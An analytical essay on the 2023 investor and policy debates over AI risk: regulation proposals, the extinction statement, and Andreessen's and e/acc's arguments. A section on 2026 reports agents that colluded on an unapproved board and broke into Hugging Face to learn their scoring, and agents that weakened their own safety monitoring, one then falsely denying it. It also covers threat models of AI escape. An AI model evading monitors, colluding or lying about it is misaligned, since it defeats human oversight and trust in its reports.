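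AutoGPT, an open-source program about two weeks old, had prompted the discussion. ChatGPT answered one request at a time, while AutoGPT broke a goal into tasks, worked through them and added new ones as it went. A friend of David Sacks had used it to plan a family wine tasting, including a budget and a venue with a lawn for the children. Chamath Palihapitiya expected tools like this to let three or four people build what had once taken forty or fifty, and wondered whether his $1 billion fund should have been $50 million.

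Palihapitiya was also the one who wanted regulation. In a tweet with over 1.2 million views, he had pointed out that new drugs, aircraft and securities all need a government agency's approval, and proposed the same for AI, modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). On the podcast he assumed that AI would be regulated whatever its makers wanted. If Congress did not create a new body, he expected officials to stretch old laws to cover AI and the Supreme Court to end up deciding. He thought this had already happened with Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. He thought an agency with its own scientists would do better, and that it could have quick routes for simple cases and slow ones for hard cases, as the FDA does.

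Palihapitiya wanted the government to require cloud providers to run AI agents in a sandbox, a closed environment where staff could watch what an agent did before releasing it. Facebook had done this with code from outside developers when he ran its developer platform. People running models privately would be exempt. Jason Calacanis compared this to cars, which people can drive without brakes on their own land but not on public roads.

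David Friedberg doubted that anyone could enforce this, because people can write and run software anywhere, and a criminal would avoid Amazon's servers and set up their own. Palihapitiya replied that American networks could block traffic from countries whose oversight they did not trust. Friedberg answered that this would lead to firewalls and monitoring across the open internet. He preferred to prohibit results, as the law already does with hacking and theft, and leave the tools alone. Nobody bans Excel, he argued, because people use it to fake accounts. He added that over 180 countries would never regulate together, so American limits would mainly send talent and profits abroad. Palihapitiya said countries did not need to regulate together, because the United States, Europe, Japan and China each have their own drug regulator and the rules overlap a good deal.

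Friedberg said that GPT-4 might take up only a few terabytes, so anyone could carry it off on a hard drive. But OpenAI had not released the model's trained parameters, and outsiders could use it only through the company's own service, where the company could refuse them access. His argument was strong for open-weight models, which anyone can download, but much weaker for the most capable models of that month.

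Sacks had two independent objections. The first was that regulation was premature because nobody knew what to test for. Drugs could be tested in double-blind controlled trials, but AI had no equivalent. A reviewer would find AutoGPT harmless in nearly every case and could only imagine the harmful ones. Palihapitiya called it "laughable" to say that nobody could test AI. Drug companies negotiate with the FDA over what each trial should measure, he said, and he was willing to bet that the teams at DeepMind and OpenAI could agree on a systematic test.

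Sacks had the stronger argument in one respect. A company applies to sell a drug for a stated disease, but a general model has no stated use, and the same program that books a wine tasting might write a fraudulent email. Testing it in a sandbox shows only how it responds to the instructions the testers thought of.

Sacks also had an objection that would apply even if good tests existed. He argued that software had produced so much because of "permissionless innovation," meaning that a student could start a project in a dormitory without asking anyone. An approval process would favour people with lawyers and political connections, he said, citing drug companies, which must raise hundreds of millions of dollars. Palihapitiya replied that drug trials are expensive because they involve thousands of human volunteers, while tests on a sealed-off copy of the internet might take only weeks. He admitted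 that some small companies would suffer, but thought avoiding the worst outcomes was "worth slowing some folks down."

Calacanis defended Palihapitiya's position for a while, then settled on self-regulation like the film industry's ratings. He was the most worried about speed. He said that while they were talking, a developer had posted a video of an AI agent building a website with working logins, and that a criminal could use the same method to make thousands of fake bank pages. Sacks answered that this was a long way from bringing down the banking system, and that the police would have AI too. He expected AI to become as powerful as the others feared and was open to regulating it later, but he first wanted to see how well the companies' own safety teams and existing criminal law could cope.

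Nearly all the dangers the hosts raised in this exchange involved misuse. They imagined phishing, emptied bank accounts, an attack on the electricity grid and a hacker bringing down an aircraft. They also discussed ChaosGPT, a version of AutoGPT whose creator had told it to destroy humanity, though Sacks considered it a joke. A system going wrong without a malicious user came up in a quip about a machine that prevents cancer by killing everyone and in Palihapitiya's passing reference to "AGI type outcomes." None of them asked whether a capable system might behave well in the sandbox because its testers were watching.

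Still, both sides of the debate gave reasons and replied to each other's. The debate also fits poorly with the idea that investors simply argued for their holdings. Palihapitiya asked for an approval process just after saying that he wanted to back hundreds of one-person startups, which such a process would delay.

### Altman's testimony and the charge of capture

On 16 May Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee and asked Congress for something close to what Palihapitiya had described. He proposed a new agency that would license the training of models above some threshold of capability and could withdraw a licence from a company that broke the safety rules. He also wanted audits by independent experts and tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape. That test concerns loss of control, which the podcasters had mostly passed over.

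Three days later the hosts returned to the subject. According to a summary of All-In's *Sam Altman plays chess with regulators, AI's "nuclear" potential, big pharma bundling* (2023), Sacks said that Altman had gone "straight for the end game here, which is regulatory capture," meaning that an established firm was shaping the rules to keep out competitors. Palihapitiya still supported careful oversight, and said that for the first time in modern history Silicon Valley was warier of a technology than Wall Street was. Friedberg pointed out that models were getting smaller and spreading more widely, which would make any licence harder to enforce.

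In April, Sacks had talked about the lack of a test standard and what would happen to student founders, but five weeks later, in May, he questioned the motive of the person proposing the rule. Licences often do protect the firms that already hold them, and OpenAI could afford lawyers that a startup could not. But a capability threshold would have left most startups alone, at least at first, and would have applied to OpenAI before anyone else. Altman had also called superhuman machine intelligence a threat to humanity in 2015, months before OpenAI existed. His fear was therefore older than his commercial interest, although that does not show that his proposal was disinterested. The charge of capture is a reason for legislators to look hard at who would have to apply for a licence, but it is little evidence of whether the models are dangerous.

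The accusation was useful to opponents of regulation because they could make it without knowing anything about AI, and Andreessen repeated it in his essay that June.

### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit run by Dan Hendrycks, published a 22-word statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) counted over 300 signatories that day.

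The list opened with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world. Hinton had told CNN that month that he had "suddenly realized that these things are getting smarter than us." The next names were Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies would all have had to stop work under the pause letter. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) observed that Altman had objected to the earlier letter's lack of nuance and then signed a text with hardly more nuance.

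The statement was easy to sign because it required nothing of anyone in particular. A chief executive could sign it and still start training a larger model, and people who disagreed completely about pauses and licences could all accept it. This made it weak as policy but not meaningless, because each lab head had now told regulators, employees and customers in writing that AI might cause human extinction, which is an odd thing to admit about one's own product if the only aim is to sell it.

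The Center for AI Safety wrote in the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared this concern. A researcher may believe that half of her colleagues are worried and still keep quiet because she does not know whether they would admit it. Once they have all signed the same statement, each of them can speak without seeming eccentric. If investors had kept silent before 2023 mainly to protect their reputations, the statement should have freed them to speak as well.

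Few investors signed the statement. A copy of the page saved on 31 May shows several hundred names. Besides the lab heads, the founders included Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection AI, Adam D'Angelo of Quora, who also sat on OpenAI's board, and Simon Last of the software company Notion. Mostaque and Leahy, who had signed the pause letter, signed this too. The signatories best known for funding AI companies were Tallinn, Moskovitz and Hogarth, who were listed respectively as a co-founder of Skype, the chief executive of Asana and a co-author of the State of AI report. Nobody shown on the page gave a venture capital firm as an affiliation.

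Some investors signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* later. By 2024 its signatories included Josh Wolfe, a co-founder of the venture firm Lux Capital, along with Bill Gates and R. Martin Chavez, vice chairman of the investment firm Sixth Street. Wolfe was only one managing partner in a year, a very small share of the venture industry. The organisers mainly sought scientists and lab leaders and may not have asked many venture partners, so their absence does not prove that they disagreed. Still, the best-known endorsement of concern about extinction came from the people who built AI and a few wealthy individuals who had been worried for years.

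The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed executives from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and added that "leaders from Meta have not signed." Meta's chief executive, Zuckerberg, had called such fears hysterical in 2016.

### What chief executives told Yale

Two weeks later, a survey appeared to show that the worry had spread to ordinary big business. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a professor at Yale, polled chief executives at an online summit in June. According to Egan's CNN report, *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*, the 119 participants included the heads of Walmart, Coca-Cola, Xerox and Zoom. Of these participants, 8% said that AI could destroy humanity in five years and 34% said in ten. The other 58% said that it could never happen and that they were "not worried."

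About 50 people make up the 42%. They were invited guests at a conference on AI, so the result cannot represent chief executives in general. Even a random sample of as many people as took the survey would have a margin of error of about nine points either way. The answers, as Egan reported them, also combined a forecast and a feeling in one option, and left no place for someone who thought disaster possible in thirty years, or possible but extremely unlikely. A chief executive who put the chance at one in a thousand might reasonably have chosen "ten years," because the question was about what AI could do.

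Reports of the answers to a second question conflict. Egan wrote that 42% of the chief executives thought talk of an AI catastrophe was overstated and 58% thought it was not. Chief Executive's *At Yale CEO Event Honoring Steven Spielberg, Little Consensus On AI Future* reverses the figures, with 42% accepting that AI could have catastrophic implications and 58% denying it. If Egan is right and the same people answered both questions, at least 16% must have said both that AI could never destroy humanity and that the danger of catastrophe was not overstated, which is possible because a catastrophe can fall well short of extinction. If *Chief Executive* is right, the same 58% could have ruled out both extinction and catastrophe, and the survey is less alarming than the headline.

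According to both reports, 87% did not think the opportunity was overstated, and many chief executives described how they were already using AI. Two experienced investors at the same event had other worries. Steve Case, the founder of AOL, wanted a rule requiring the large platforms to keep their models open to startups, because in his experience dominant companies cut off the businesses built on them once they had won. Roger McNamee, an early investor in Facebook who later turned against it, suspected that the companies were using hype to persuade everyone that AI was inevitable while rising interest rates made it harder to offer cheaply. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had chaired the hearing at which Altman testified, told the same audience that he wanted a licensing commission modelled on the FDA.

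## Marc Andreessen's case against AI risk, argument by argument

Marc Andreessen (2023) published *Why AI Will Save the World* on 6 June 2023, a week after the lab heads signed the statement on extinction. He was responding to that spring's warnings about AI, and he combined objections the *All-In* hosts had made piecemeal with several of his own.

Andreessen first argues that AI should improve nearly everything people do, because studies link higher intelligence in people to better health, income, schooling and much else, and AI adds machine intelligence to what people already have. He then lists five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, make inequality crippling, or help bad people do bad things. He accepts only the last, and adds a danger of his own, a Chinese victory in the race for AI.

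Only the first and last of the five concern catastrophe. When Andreessen wrote about the ruin of society, he mostly meant hate speech and misinformation, and he confused two debates. He wrote that people worried about harmful output had partly taken over the AI risk movement, and that their term was "AI alignment." But researchers who feared losing control of AI used that term for their own technical work, and Ian Hogarth had used it that way in the *Financial Times* in April. Readers who relied on Andreessen's definition would have mistaken this research for a plan to censor chatbots.

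### Why he wrote it

Andreessen explained later that month, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, why he had written the essay. He told Ben Thompson that the technology industry had a duty to explain itself, because its work was complicated and few outsiders explained it well. The prospect of new laws was a more urgent reason. People he considered hysterical had the attention of lawmakers in Washington and Brussels, and he felt he "couldn't just let that continue." Shin (2023) put that reason in the headline of a *Fortune* article about the interview.

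Thompson raised the cynical reading that Andreessen was defending his investments, and Andreessen answered by repeating that the industry should explain itself. Although Thompson had told readers that he mostly agreed with Andreessen, he asked several of the best questions Andreessen was asked that year.

Andreessen compared the fear of AI to the public debate over Covid, which he said had stopped responding to evidence. But he also recalled that his firm had banned handshakes before other American companies took the virus seriously, and that journalists had called the ban racist. The ban probably did little, because the virus turned out to spread through the air, but the early alarm was justified and the people who ridiculed it were wrong. The pandemic is therefore as good a reason to avoid ridiculing early warnings as it is to avoid panic.

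His other historical argument was that people had panicked over electric light, cars, radio and the internet. He cited the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old alarms about new technology. In published notes on the essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted a bad outcome, and whether the archive included those people. A collection of failed warnings cannot show how often warnings fail. Andreessen conceded that a panic may contain a legitimate worry, so past panics are weak evidence about AI, and his case depends on the arguments that follow.

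### Whether something that is not alive can have goals

Andreessen's first argument is that AI cannot decide to kill people because it is not alive and so wants nothing. Evolution shaped animals to fight for survival, he argues, whereas AI is code that people write, own and control, and it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He therefore calls the fear that AI might decide to kill people a "category error," meaning that it attributes to a machine motives that only living things can have.

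Andreessen made the point better in the interview, where he did not rely on a definition of life. Thompson suggested that chimpanzees might once have told each other not to worry about humans. Andreessen replied that billions of years of conflict had left both species wired for combat, while a machine has only what its designers put into it. On this argument, the urge to dominate comes from an evolutionary history that machines lack.

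Andreessen did not speak for all investors, and some of the sharpest criticism came from another venture firm. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* joked that Andreessen's "not alive" sentence could win a prize for fitting so many questionable assumptions into so few words. It also praised a reply by Albert Wenger, a partner at Union Square Ventures.

The most questionable assumption is about what it takes to have a goal. A chess program is not alive and has no desires, but it will still take a careless player's queen, and the player can predict its moves only by treating it as trying to win. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the case that AI could escape control, following the same path from proxy gaming to power-seeking that Hendrycks and colleagues described. That case requires a goal only in this limited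 sense. The paper adds that a system will tend to resist changes to its goal, and may succeed if it has become much more capable than the people trying to correct it.

Any of these steps could be wrong, but none involves life or evolution. The search for resources comes from planning, so Andreessen's point about inherited aggression does not apply to it.

Thompson also asked about Nick Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment, which relies on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Andreessen found this absurd, saying that a machine clever enough to evade every control would not be "so stupid" as to care only about paperclips. He added that anyone could already have a good moral argument with GPT or Bard.

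Thompson replied that Andreessen seemed to hold his own orthogonality thesis, in which a machine could be more intelligent than people and have no will at all. Andreessen responded only by comparing his opponents' theory to the Marxist idea of false consciousness, but the objection is serious. He needs to claim that great intelligence brings sensible goals to dismiss the paperclip machine, and that intelligence does not bring goals to dismiss the machine that wants something. If the first claim is true, a very intelligent machine has goals and is not much like a toaster. If the second is true, a machine could pursue paperclips as readily as anything else.

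Andreessen's remark about moral argument is stronger. Language models do understand a good deal of what people mean and value, which counts against scenarios in which a machine causes a catastrophe by taking an order too literally. But this does not show that a model will act on what it understands, since people also do things they know are wrong.

Jacobs noticed another inconsistency. Early in the essay, Andreessen promises every child an "infinitely compassionate" AI tutor, but a few pages later he describes AI as only maths and code. Andreessen could answer that "compassionate" describes the tutor's behaviour, not its feelings, but then other people could call a machine "hostile" in the same sense.

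These replies answer the claim that dangerous systems are impossible, but they do not show that such systems are likely, and one of the replies is weaker than it looks. Andreessen complained that whenever he proposed an obstacle, people who feared AI replied that the machine would be clever enough to get around it. Swoboda and colleagues do reason this way about switching off a superintelligence. They define it as far better than humans at almost everything, and conclude that it could copy itself, hide in the power grid and foresee any attempt to stop it. That conclusion follows from the definition, but it does not show that anyone will build such a machine, or that the first system to misbehave will be that capable.

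### Whether anyone can test the fear

Andreessen's second argument is that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, and that people who fear extinction name no observation that would prove them wrong and no measure that would show a danger zone was near. He therefore considers their claim speculation, and thinks governments should not make decisions on speculation alone. He told Thompson that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was fine as a thought experiment or as science fiction, but that he found no engineering in it.

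Andreessen had a point about that spring's campaigns, because the pause letter's threshold was vague and nobody can test a claim about human extinction by experiment. Swoboda and colleagues, who reject several sceptical arguments, admit that new abilities can appear in models without warning and that tools for explaining a model's inner workings can mislead. They conclude that experts will struggle to agree on when a model has become dangerous, which is close to Andreessen's complaint. But they see this uncertainty as a reason for care, while he sees it as a reason to carry on building.

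Researchers can test the steps that lead to a catastrophe one at a time. They can check whether a model copies itself when it has the chance, behaves differently when there are signs that nobody is watching, or works around an attempt to stop it. Altman had proposed the first of these tests to the Senate three weeks before Andreessen's essay appeared. If a model did none of these things under hard testing, that would be evidence against the fear of catastrophe.

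Thompson then asked what testable hypothesis supported Andreessen's own position. Andreessen responded by asking whether existing systems were seizing their computers and declaring themselves "emperor of earth." They were not, but his opponents did not expect the models of 2023 to do so either, so the observation did not favor either side.

Thompson tried again, asking what would change Andreessen's mind. This time Andreessen said he would worry if the machine started to do "incredibly devious things that it has decided to do," such as building its own chip factories, developing its own fusion generator or hiring someone to kill him. These signs would come very late, because a system that already ran its own chip factory would be hard to switch off.

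The main disagreement is over whether people can learn to control AI by trial and error. Andreessen's method is to build a technology, test it, discover the risks and contain them, as people did with every earlier invention, from fire to microchips. Swoboda and colleagues reply that humanity would probably get only one chance with a superintelligence. Andreessen's method may work if serious misbehaviour first appears in systems that people can still correct. It fails if the first unmistakable sign comes too late for correction. Eric Schmidt, an early investor in Anthropic, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't simply notice and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, according to Swoboda and colleagues, though he was thinking of malicious people, not a runaway machine.

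### Agents outside their instructions in 2026

Three years after the interview, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, provided some evidence of the kind Andreessen had asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unapproved message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation calculated their scores.

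In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

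None of these agents was alive, yet hundreds of them got past barriers meant to keep them apart and worked together towards an end that nobody had set them. Andreessen's inference from "not alive" to "no goals" therefore gives no assurance about how a system will behave. The break-in looks like proxy gaming, since a score is only a stand-in for the skill that the evaluators wanted to measure. It also weakens the claim that the fear makes no predictions. Researchers had long predicted that capable systems would pursue such stand-ins in unintended ways, and these agents did so on a large scale.

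The cases do not show that AI wants to kill anyone. Hacking was part of the job in a cybersecurity evaluation, so the agents stretched their assignment more than they abandoned it. Nothing in either case shows a goal that lasted beyond the task or a plan to survive. Investigators could reconstruct what happened, and Andreessen could fairly say that this is how engineers find and fix faults. Companies disclose only the incidents they notice, so two reports cannot show how often agents behave like this. As for Andreessen's own condition, disabling a monitor and then denying it sounds devious, but OpenAI could not say whether the agent "decided" to deceive anyone.

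Andreessen's position had changed little by then. According to the notes to a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he thinks utopians and doomers both expect change to come too fast. In a June conversation, *Beyond P(doom)*, Andreessen and Girishankar (2026) discussed regulation and infrastructure as the main barriers to progress. P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Both sources appeared before the Hugging Face break-in, so they cannot show whether he thought the break-in met his condition.

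### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen's third argument, which doesn't depend on the first two, compares AI regulation to Prohibition. In the 1920s, devout Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drink was destroying society, and bootleggers profited from it because it removed their legal competitors. Andreessen likens the Baptists to people who sincerely believe in AI catastrophe, and the bootleggers to chief executives who would make more money if the government licensed a few AI companies and shut out startups and open-source developers. The bootleggers understand politics better, he argues, so they end up shaping the rules. He concludes that AI regulation will produce a cartel even if the reformers are sincere, and "even when the Baptists are right."

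That last concession makes this his best argument. It is about the effects of regulation and does not depend on whether AI is dangerous. It is also stronger than David Sacks's accusation in May that Altman was seeking regulatory capture, because it can be made without knowing Altman's motives. It requires only that established firms have more lawyers involved when officials write the details.

Andreessen's evidence is weaker. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was supposed to deal with "too big to fail" banks, and says that the same banks are now much larger. But some of them grew by buying failing rivals in 2008, before the law existed, and a bank's size does not show who wrote the rules or whether they made the bank safer. One case also would not establish that reform movements usually end this way.

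Swoboda and colleagues, discussing a related argument, observe that executives in the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the dangers of their products. By the same logic, a company that wanted friendly rules would be unlikely to announce that its product might cause extinction, since that would invite strict ones. Swoboda and colleagues also mention a 2024 complaint in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks. This reply has limits, because a business customer, unlike a smoker worried about their own lungs, may take "dangerous" to mean "powerful." A chief executive could also warn about distant extinction while keeping quiet about current faults.

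If Andreessen's argument is right, the largest firms will support binding rules once legislators write them, and California's SB 1047 tested that prediction in 2024. The argument also applies to his own side. Some people opposed AI rules because they sincerely believed in open software, and venture firms stood to profit if the opposition succeeded. At the end of his essay, he writes that he and his firm are thrilled to back as many AI engineers as they can. Andreessen Horowitz later made its case to governments in formal submissions, and it had as much at stake as any lab.

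If regulatory capture is likely, legislators have reason to exempt small companies, limit rules to the most expensive models and keep the labs from writing the tests. The risk of capture justifies having no rules only if a cartel would do more harm than the rules would prevent, which depends on how dangerous AI is.

### Credit, salaries and cults

Andreessen said it is not enough to question people's motives, but he also questioned them at length, offering three explanations for why people claim to fear AI. He argued that those who build it want credit for its importance, as John von Neumann suggested about Robert Oppenheimer's guilt over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." Professional safety researchers, he wrote, are "paid to be doomers." He described the rest as belonging to something like an apocalypse cult, which had attracted rich donors, including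 Sam Bankman-Fried. To support the comparison, Andreessen quoted a definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming total transformation of society, and inserted AI into it in square brackets.

None of this shows whether the fear is justified, since people can profit from warning about a real problem, as dentists do when they find cavities. Jacobs also checked one of the links behind the claim that people were being paid to attack AI. The link did not support the claim, because it led to Stanford, where researchers already employed by the university had reported benefits of AI along with their concerns.

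Some people warn about AI risk for reasons other than salary. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 mainly so that he could criticise the company freely, according to Swoboda and colleagues. Risto Uuk, one of those colleagues, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. That is a possible conflict of interest, but readers can check the paper's logic for themselves.

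Andreessen also treated his most extreme opponent as representative of the rest. He wrote that their position was "already calling for physical violence," and linked to a *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who wanted governments to be willing to bomb data centres that broke an international ban. Jacobs remarked that Yudkowsky was about as far from a typical critic as possible. Neither the pause letter nor the statement on extinction contained a similar proposal.

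Andreessen's advice to watch the builders' actions rather than their words is more useful. The lab heads who signed the statement went on training larger models, and conduct is reasonable evidence of belief. But they may have done so because they doubted the danger or because they believed a rival would build the same thing with less care. Either way, their conduct is better evidence of their own thinking than of the size of the risk.

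In the interview he added that great scientists often judge badly outside their own field, citing the nuclear physicists who campaigned against both nuclear weapons and nuclear power. That caution is fair for Hinton's predictions about how society will respond to AI, but less so for his descriptions of what neural networks can learn, since that is his field. Thompson asked whether the objection also applied to Andreessen, the co-founder of Netscape. Andreessen said he was only one voice and, unlike the doomsayers, favoured humility and small steps. Yet three weeks earlier he had written that if AI ever replaced all human labour, the result would be a "material utopia" beyond anything Adam Smith or Karl Marx had imagined.

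### Criminals with AI

Misuse is the one fear on the list that Andreessen shares. He agrees that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, but argues that governments cannot lock it away like plutonium, because courses, papers and open-source models are already everywhere and only a world government watching every computer could stop their spread. He adds that almost everything a criminal might do with AI is already a crime, and that the abilities that help attackers also help defenders. He therefore wants governments to enforce existing laws and use AI for defence. *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world*, a post on the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution, reprinted this passage and called the essay "self-recommending."

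This policy is sensible for fraud and hacking, and close to what David Friedberg had argued on *All-In*. It is much less convincing for weapons that could kill millions. Criminal law works mainly by threatening punishment afterwards, which would do little to deter a group like Aum Shinrikyo. Making a biological weapon was already illegal, so the risk depends more on how many people are able to make one. AI could raise that number by guiding people who lack expert knowledge, and Swoboda and colleagues note that the cost of making genes to order is also falling.

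Defence is also easier in some fields than in others. Andreessen's example is fake video, which he would counter with cryptographic signatures that prove a recording is genuine. Checking a signature is almost instant and costs almost nothing. But a new virus has to be released successfully only once, and defenders must then develop a vaccine, manufacture it and persuade hundreds of millions of people to take it.

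Andreessen himself undermined the claim that nobody could control AI. He told Thompson about a fantasy in which a newborn hostile AI, bent on taking over the world, tries to order chips from Nvidia and finds them sold out. The joke relies on a real shortage. If the most capable models need huge numbers of scarce chips from very few suppliers, then his description of AI as "like air" does not fit those models, and officials could track who is training them. He even said that keeping advanced chips from China for some years would be "fair enough" if anyone could make it work, which he doubted.

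The critics also have a problem here, because running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it, and nobody can recall the copies once a developer has published a model's parameters. Tracking chips could therefore affect who builds the most capable models and whether they release them, but it could not control models that people have already downloaded.

### The race with China

Andreessen ended with what he called the "single greatest risk", that China would lead in AI. He argued that China's government sees AI as a tool for controlling its population and intends to spread that system abroad through its phone networks, loans and apps. In his view, whoever leads in AI will decide which vision prevails, so a Western slowdown would help China, and the United States should develop AI as fast as it can, much as Ronald Reagan outcompeted the Soviet Union. The Decoder's *Will AI save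 the world?* summarises the plan that followed: let large companies and startups build aggressively, prevent the large ones from forming a protected cartel, allow open-source AI to spread freely, and have governments and companies manage risks together.

Thompson asked whether open source, which China could download, conflicted with beating China. Andreessen replied that he assumed Chinese spies had thoroughly penetrated the American labs and received "nightly updates" on everything, so open source would give China nothing it didn't already have. He offered no evidence about AI labs, only the long record of Chinese theft of American technology. But if he was right, his argument for speed is much weaker, because China would get every American advance within a day and no lead could last. The two countries could then compete only on how soon their economies put AI to use. The essay does urge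 fast adoption, but a safety rule that applied only to training the most capable models would barely slow adoption.

Andreessen's ranking of risks also depends on his first argument. Losing the race to China can be the greatest danger only if people are very unlikely to lose control of AI. If that risk is substantial, a race would increase it, and the winner would suffer along with the loser.

Andreessen's opponents had no complete answer on China either. The Future of Life Institute replied that China could not catch up in six months, but that does not apply to a slowdown lasting years, and nobody had obtained a promise that Chinese labs would stop too. Anyone who takes seriously both the danger from AI itself and the danger of China taking the lead has to weigh one against the other, which Andreessen avoided by treating the first as imaginary.

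### The manifesto of October 2023

Andreessen (2023) returned to the subject with less patience in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October. Fortune (2023) described it as a 5,000-word sequel that pushed the themes of the June essay to new extremes. Only a few paragraphs are about AI, and the rest cover growth, markets, energy and the people he believed stood in their way.

The main new claim about AI is a moral one. Andreessen argues that slowing AI down will cause deaths because AI will prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and much else, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder." His argument leaves out the lives that a delay might save. If a delay caused a million deaths, to invent a figure, it would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction for the world's roughly eight billion people by more than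 one in 8,000. The argument will persuade people who think that extinction is impossible or that delay would not make AI any safer. Anyone else needs an estimate of the risk, and Andreessen provides none.

He also named his enemies, which he said were bad ideas and not bad people. He described a "demoralization campaign" against technology that had lasted for six decades under many names. The first he listed was "existential risk", and the others included sustainability, social responsibility, the precautionary principle (the rule that the makers of something new should show that it is safe), trust and safety, tech ethics and risk management. In June he had treated the fear of extinction as a mistake and tried to refute it. By October he listed it among things to oppose, next to corporate environmental policies, and readers could reject it without reading an argument against it.

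Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared the manifesto with texts by two organisations, one worried about extinction and the other focused on present harms. They found that Andreessen recast worries about ethics, inequality and precaution as irrational or ideological, and made optimism a moral duty. They read only one text for each outlook, so their finding about the manifesto can't be generalised to everyone who wanted AI to move faster.

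The attack on risk management was badly timed, because Bankman-Fried's fraud trial was under way that month. Axios argued in *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) that the trial showed what happens when a company ignores risk management in pursuit of growth, though it acknowledged that Andreessen's firm had not invested in FTX. In June, Andreessen had himself used Bankman-Fried to discredit people who feared AI. Neither argument is much evidence about the safety of AI.

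Other critics made the charge of religion against Andreessen himself. Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, counted 113 uses of "we believe" in the text and called it a credo for a religion of progress. Even Max Olson, a sympathetic reader, wondered in a comment on Andreessen's Substack whether the ideology was slowly becoming a religion. The comparison is fair, but like Andreessen's comparison of AI safety to a cult, it doesn't show that the beliefs are false, because people can hold true beliefs devoutly.

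A more damaging problem is that the manifesto contradicts the interview. In June, Andreessen traced the fear of AI to the singularity, the idea that machines will one day surpass humans and transform everything, and to Ray Kurzweil, who popularised it. He rejected both the hopeful and the fearful versions as dreams of total transformation. In October he still denied being a utopian, but he now believed that an "intelligence takeoff" was coming and that people should deliberately speed up technology to fulfil Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. A rapid takeoff in machine intelligence is also a step in the argument that AI could escape human control. Andreessen had therefore accepted a premise he called speculation four months earlier, which makes it harder to maintain that AI is as harmless as a toaster.

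Andreessen listed "patron saints" in place of footnotes. They include Adam Smith, Kurzweil, Friedrich Nietzsche, the fictional industrialist John Galt and Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian Futurist who glorified war and later supported Mussolini. The first two on the list are @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, pseudonymous accounts from an online movement called effective accelerationism.

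## Effective accelerationism and its critics

The owners of the two accounts at the top of Andreessen's list of patron saints had launched effective accelerationism (e/acc) about a year and a half earlier. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, ran @BasedBeffJezos. The owner of @bayeslord was still anonymous at the end of 2023. The two had a more ambitious theory than Andreessen's, in which the universe itself favours growth and anyone who restrains it is working against nature.

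### How it began

The movement grew out of late-night conversations on Twitter Spaces, a voice service, early in the Covid pandemic. *Tech Strikes Back*, a 2024 essay by Nadia Asparouhova in *The New Atlantis*, describes Verdon and a handful of others, many of them frustrated engineers at large technology companies, who used pseudonyms to avoid trouble at work. In *Twitter Spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of one such conversation, Verdon recalled that they had bonded by "ripping on EAs and AI safety." EAs are effective altruists, and the name "effective accelerationism" mocks theirs. The founders were therefore hostile to AI safety before ChatGPT and the pause letter.

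Verdon announced e/acc in a May 2022 tweet that he says was partly a joke. Someone using the account name Swarthy wrote an early post on the idea, and in July Verdon and bayeslord published the movement's main text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, on Substack.

A footnote credits the English philosopher Nick Land with the view that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Land had described technology and capital as a single machine that drives history, speeds itself up and is indifferent to human hopes and suffering. Verdon and bayeslord adopted this idea but were much more optimistic about where it would lead. Verdon also borrowed "hyperstition," a term from Land's circle for a belief that helps make itself true. He thought pessimism about technology was making a bad future more likely, and he wanted to spread optimism to make a good one more likely.

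### The argument from physics

The argument starts with free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do useful work. Living things take in free energy and give off heat, which raises entropy, roughly a measure of how far energy has spread into useless forms. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter driven by an outside energy source tends to rearrange itself into forms that absorb and dissipate that energy well, and that life may have begun this way. Verdon and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy.

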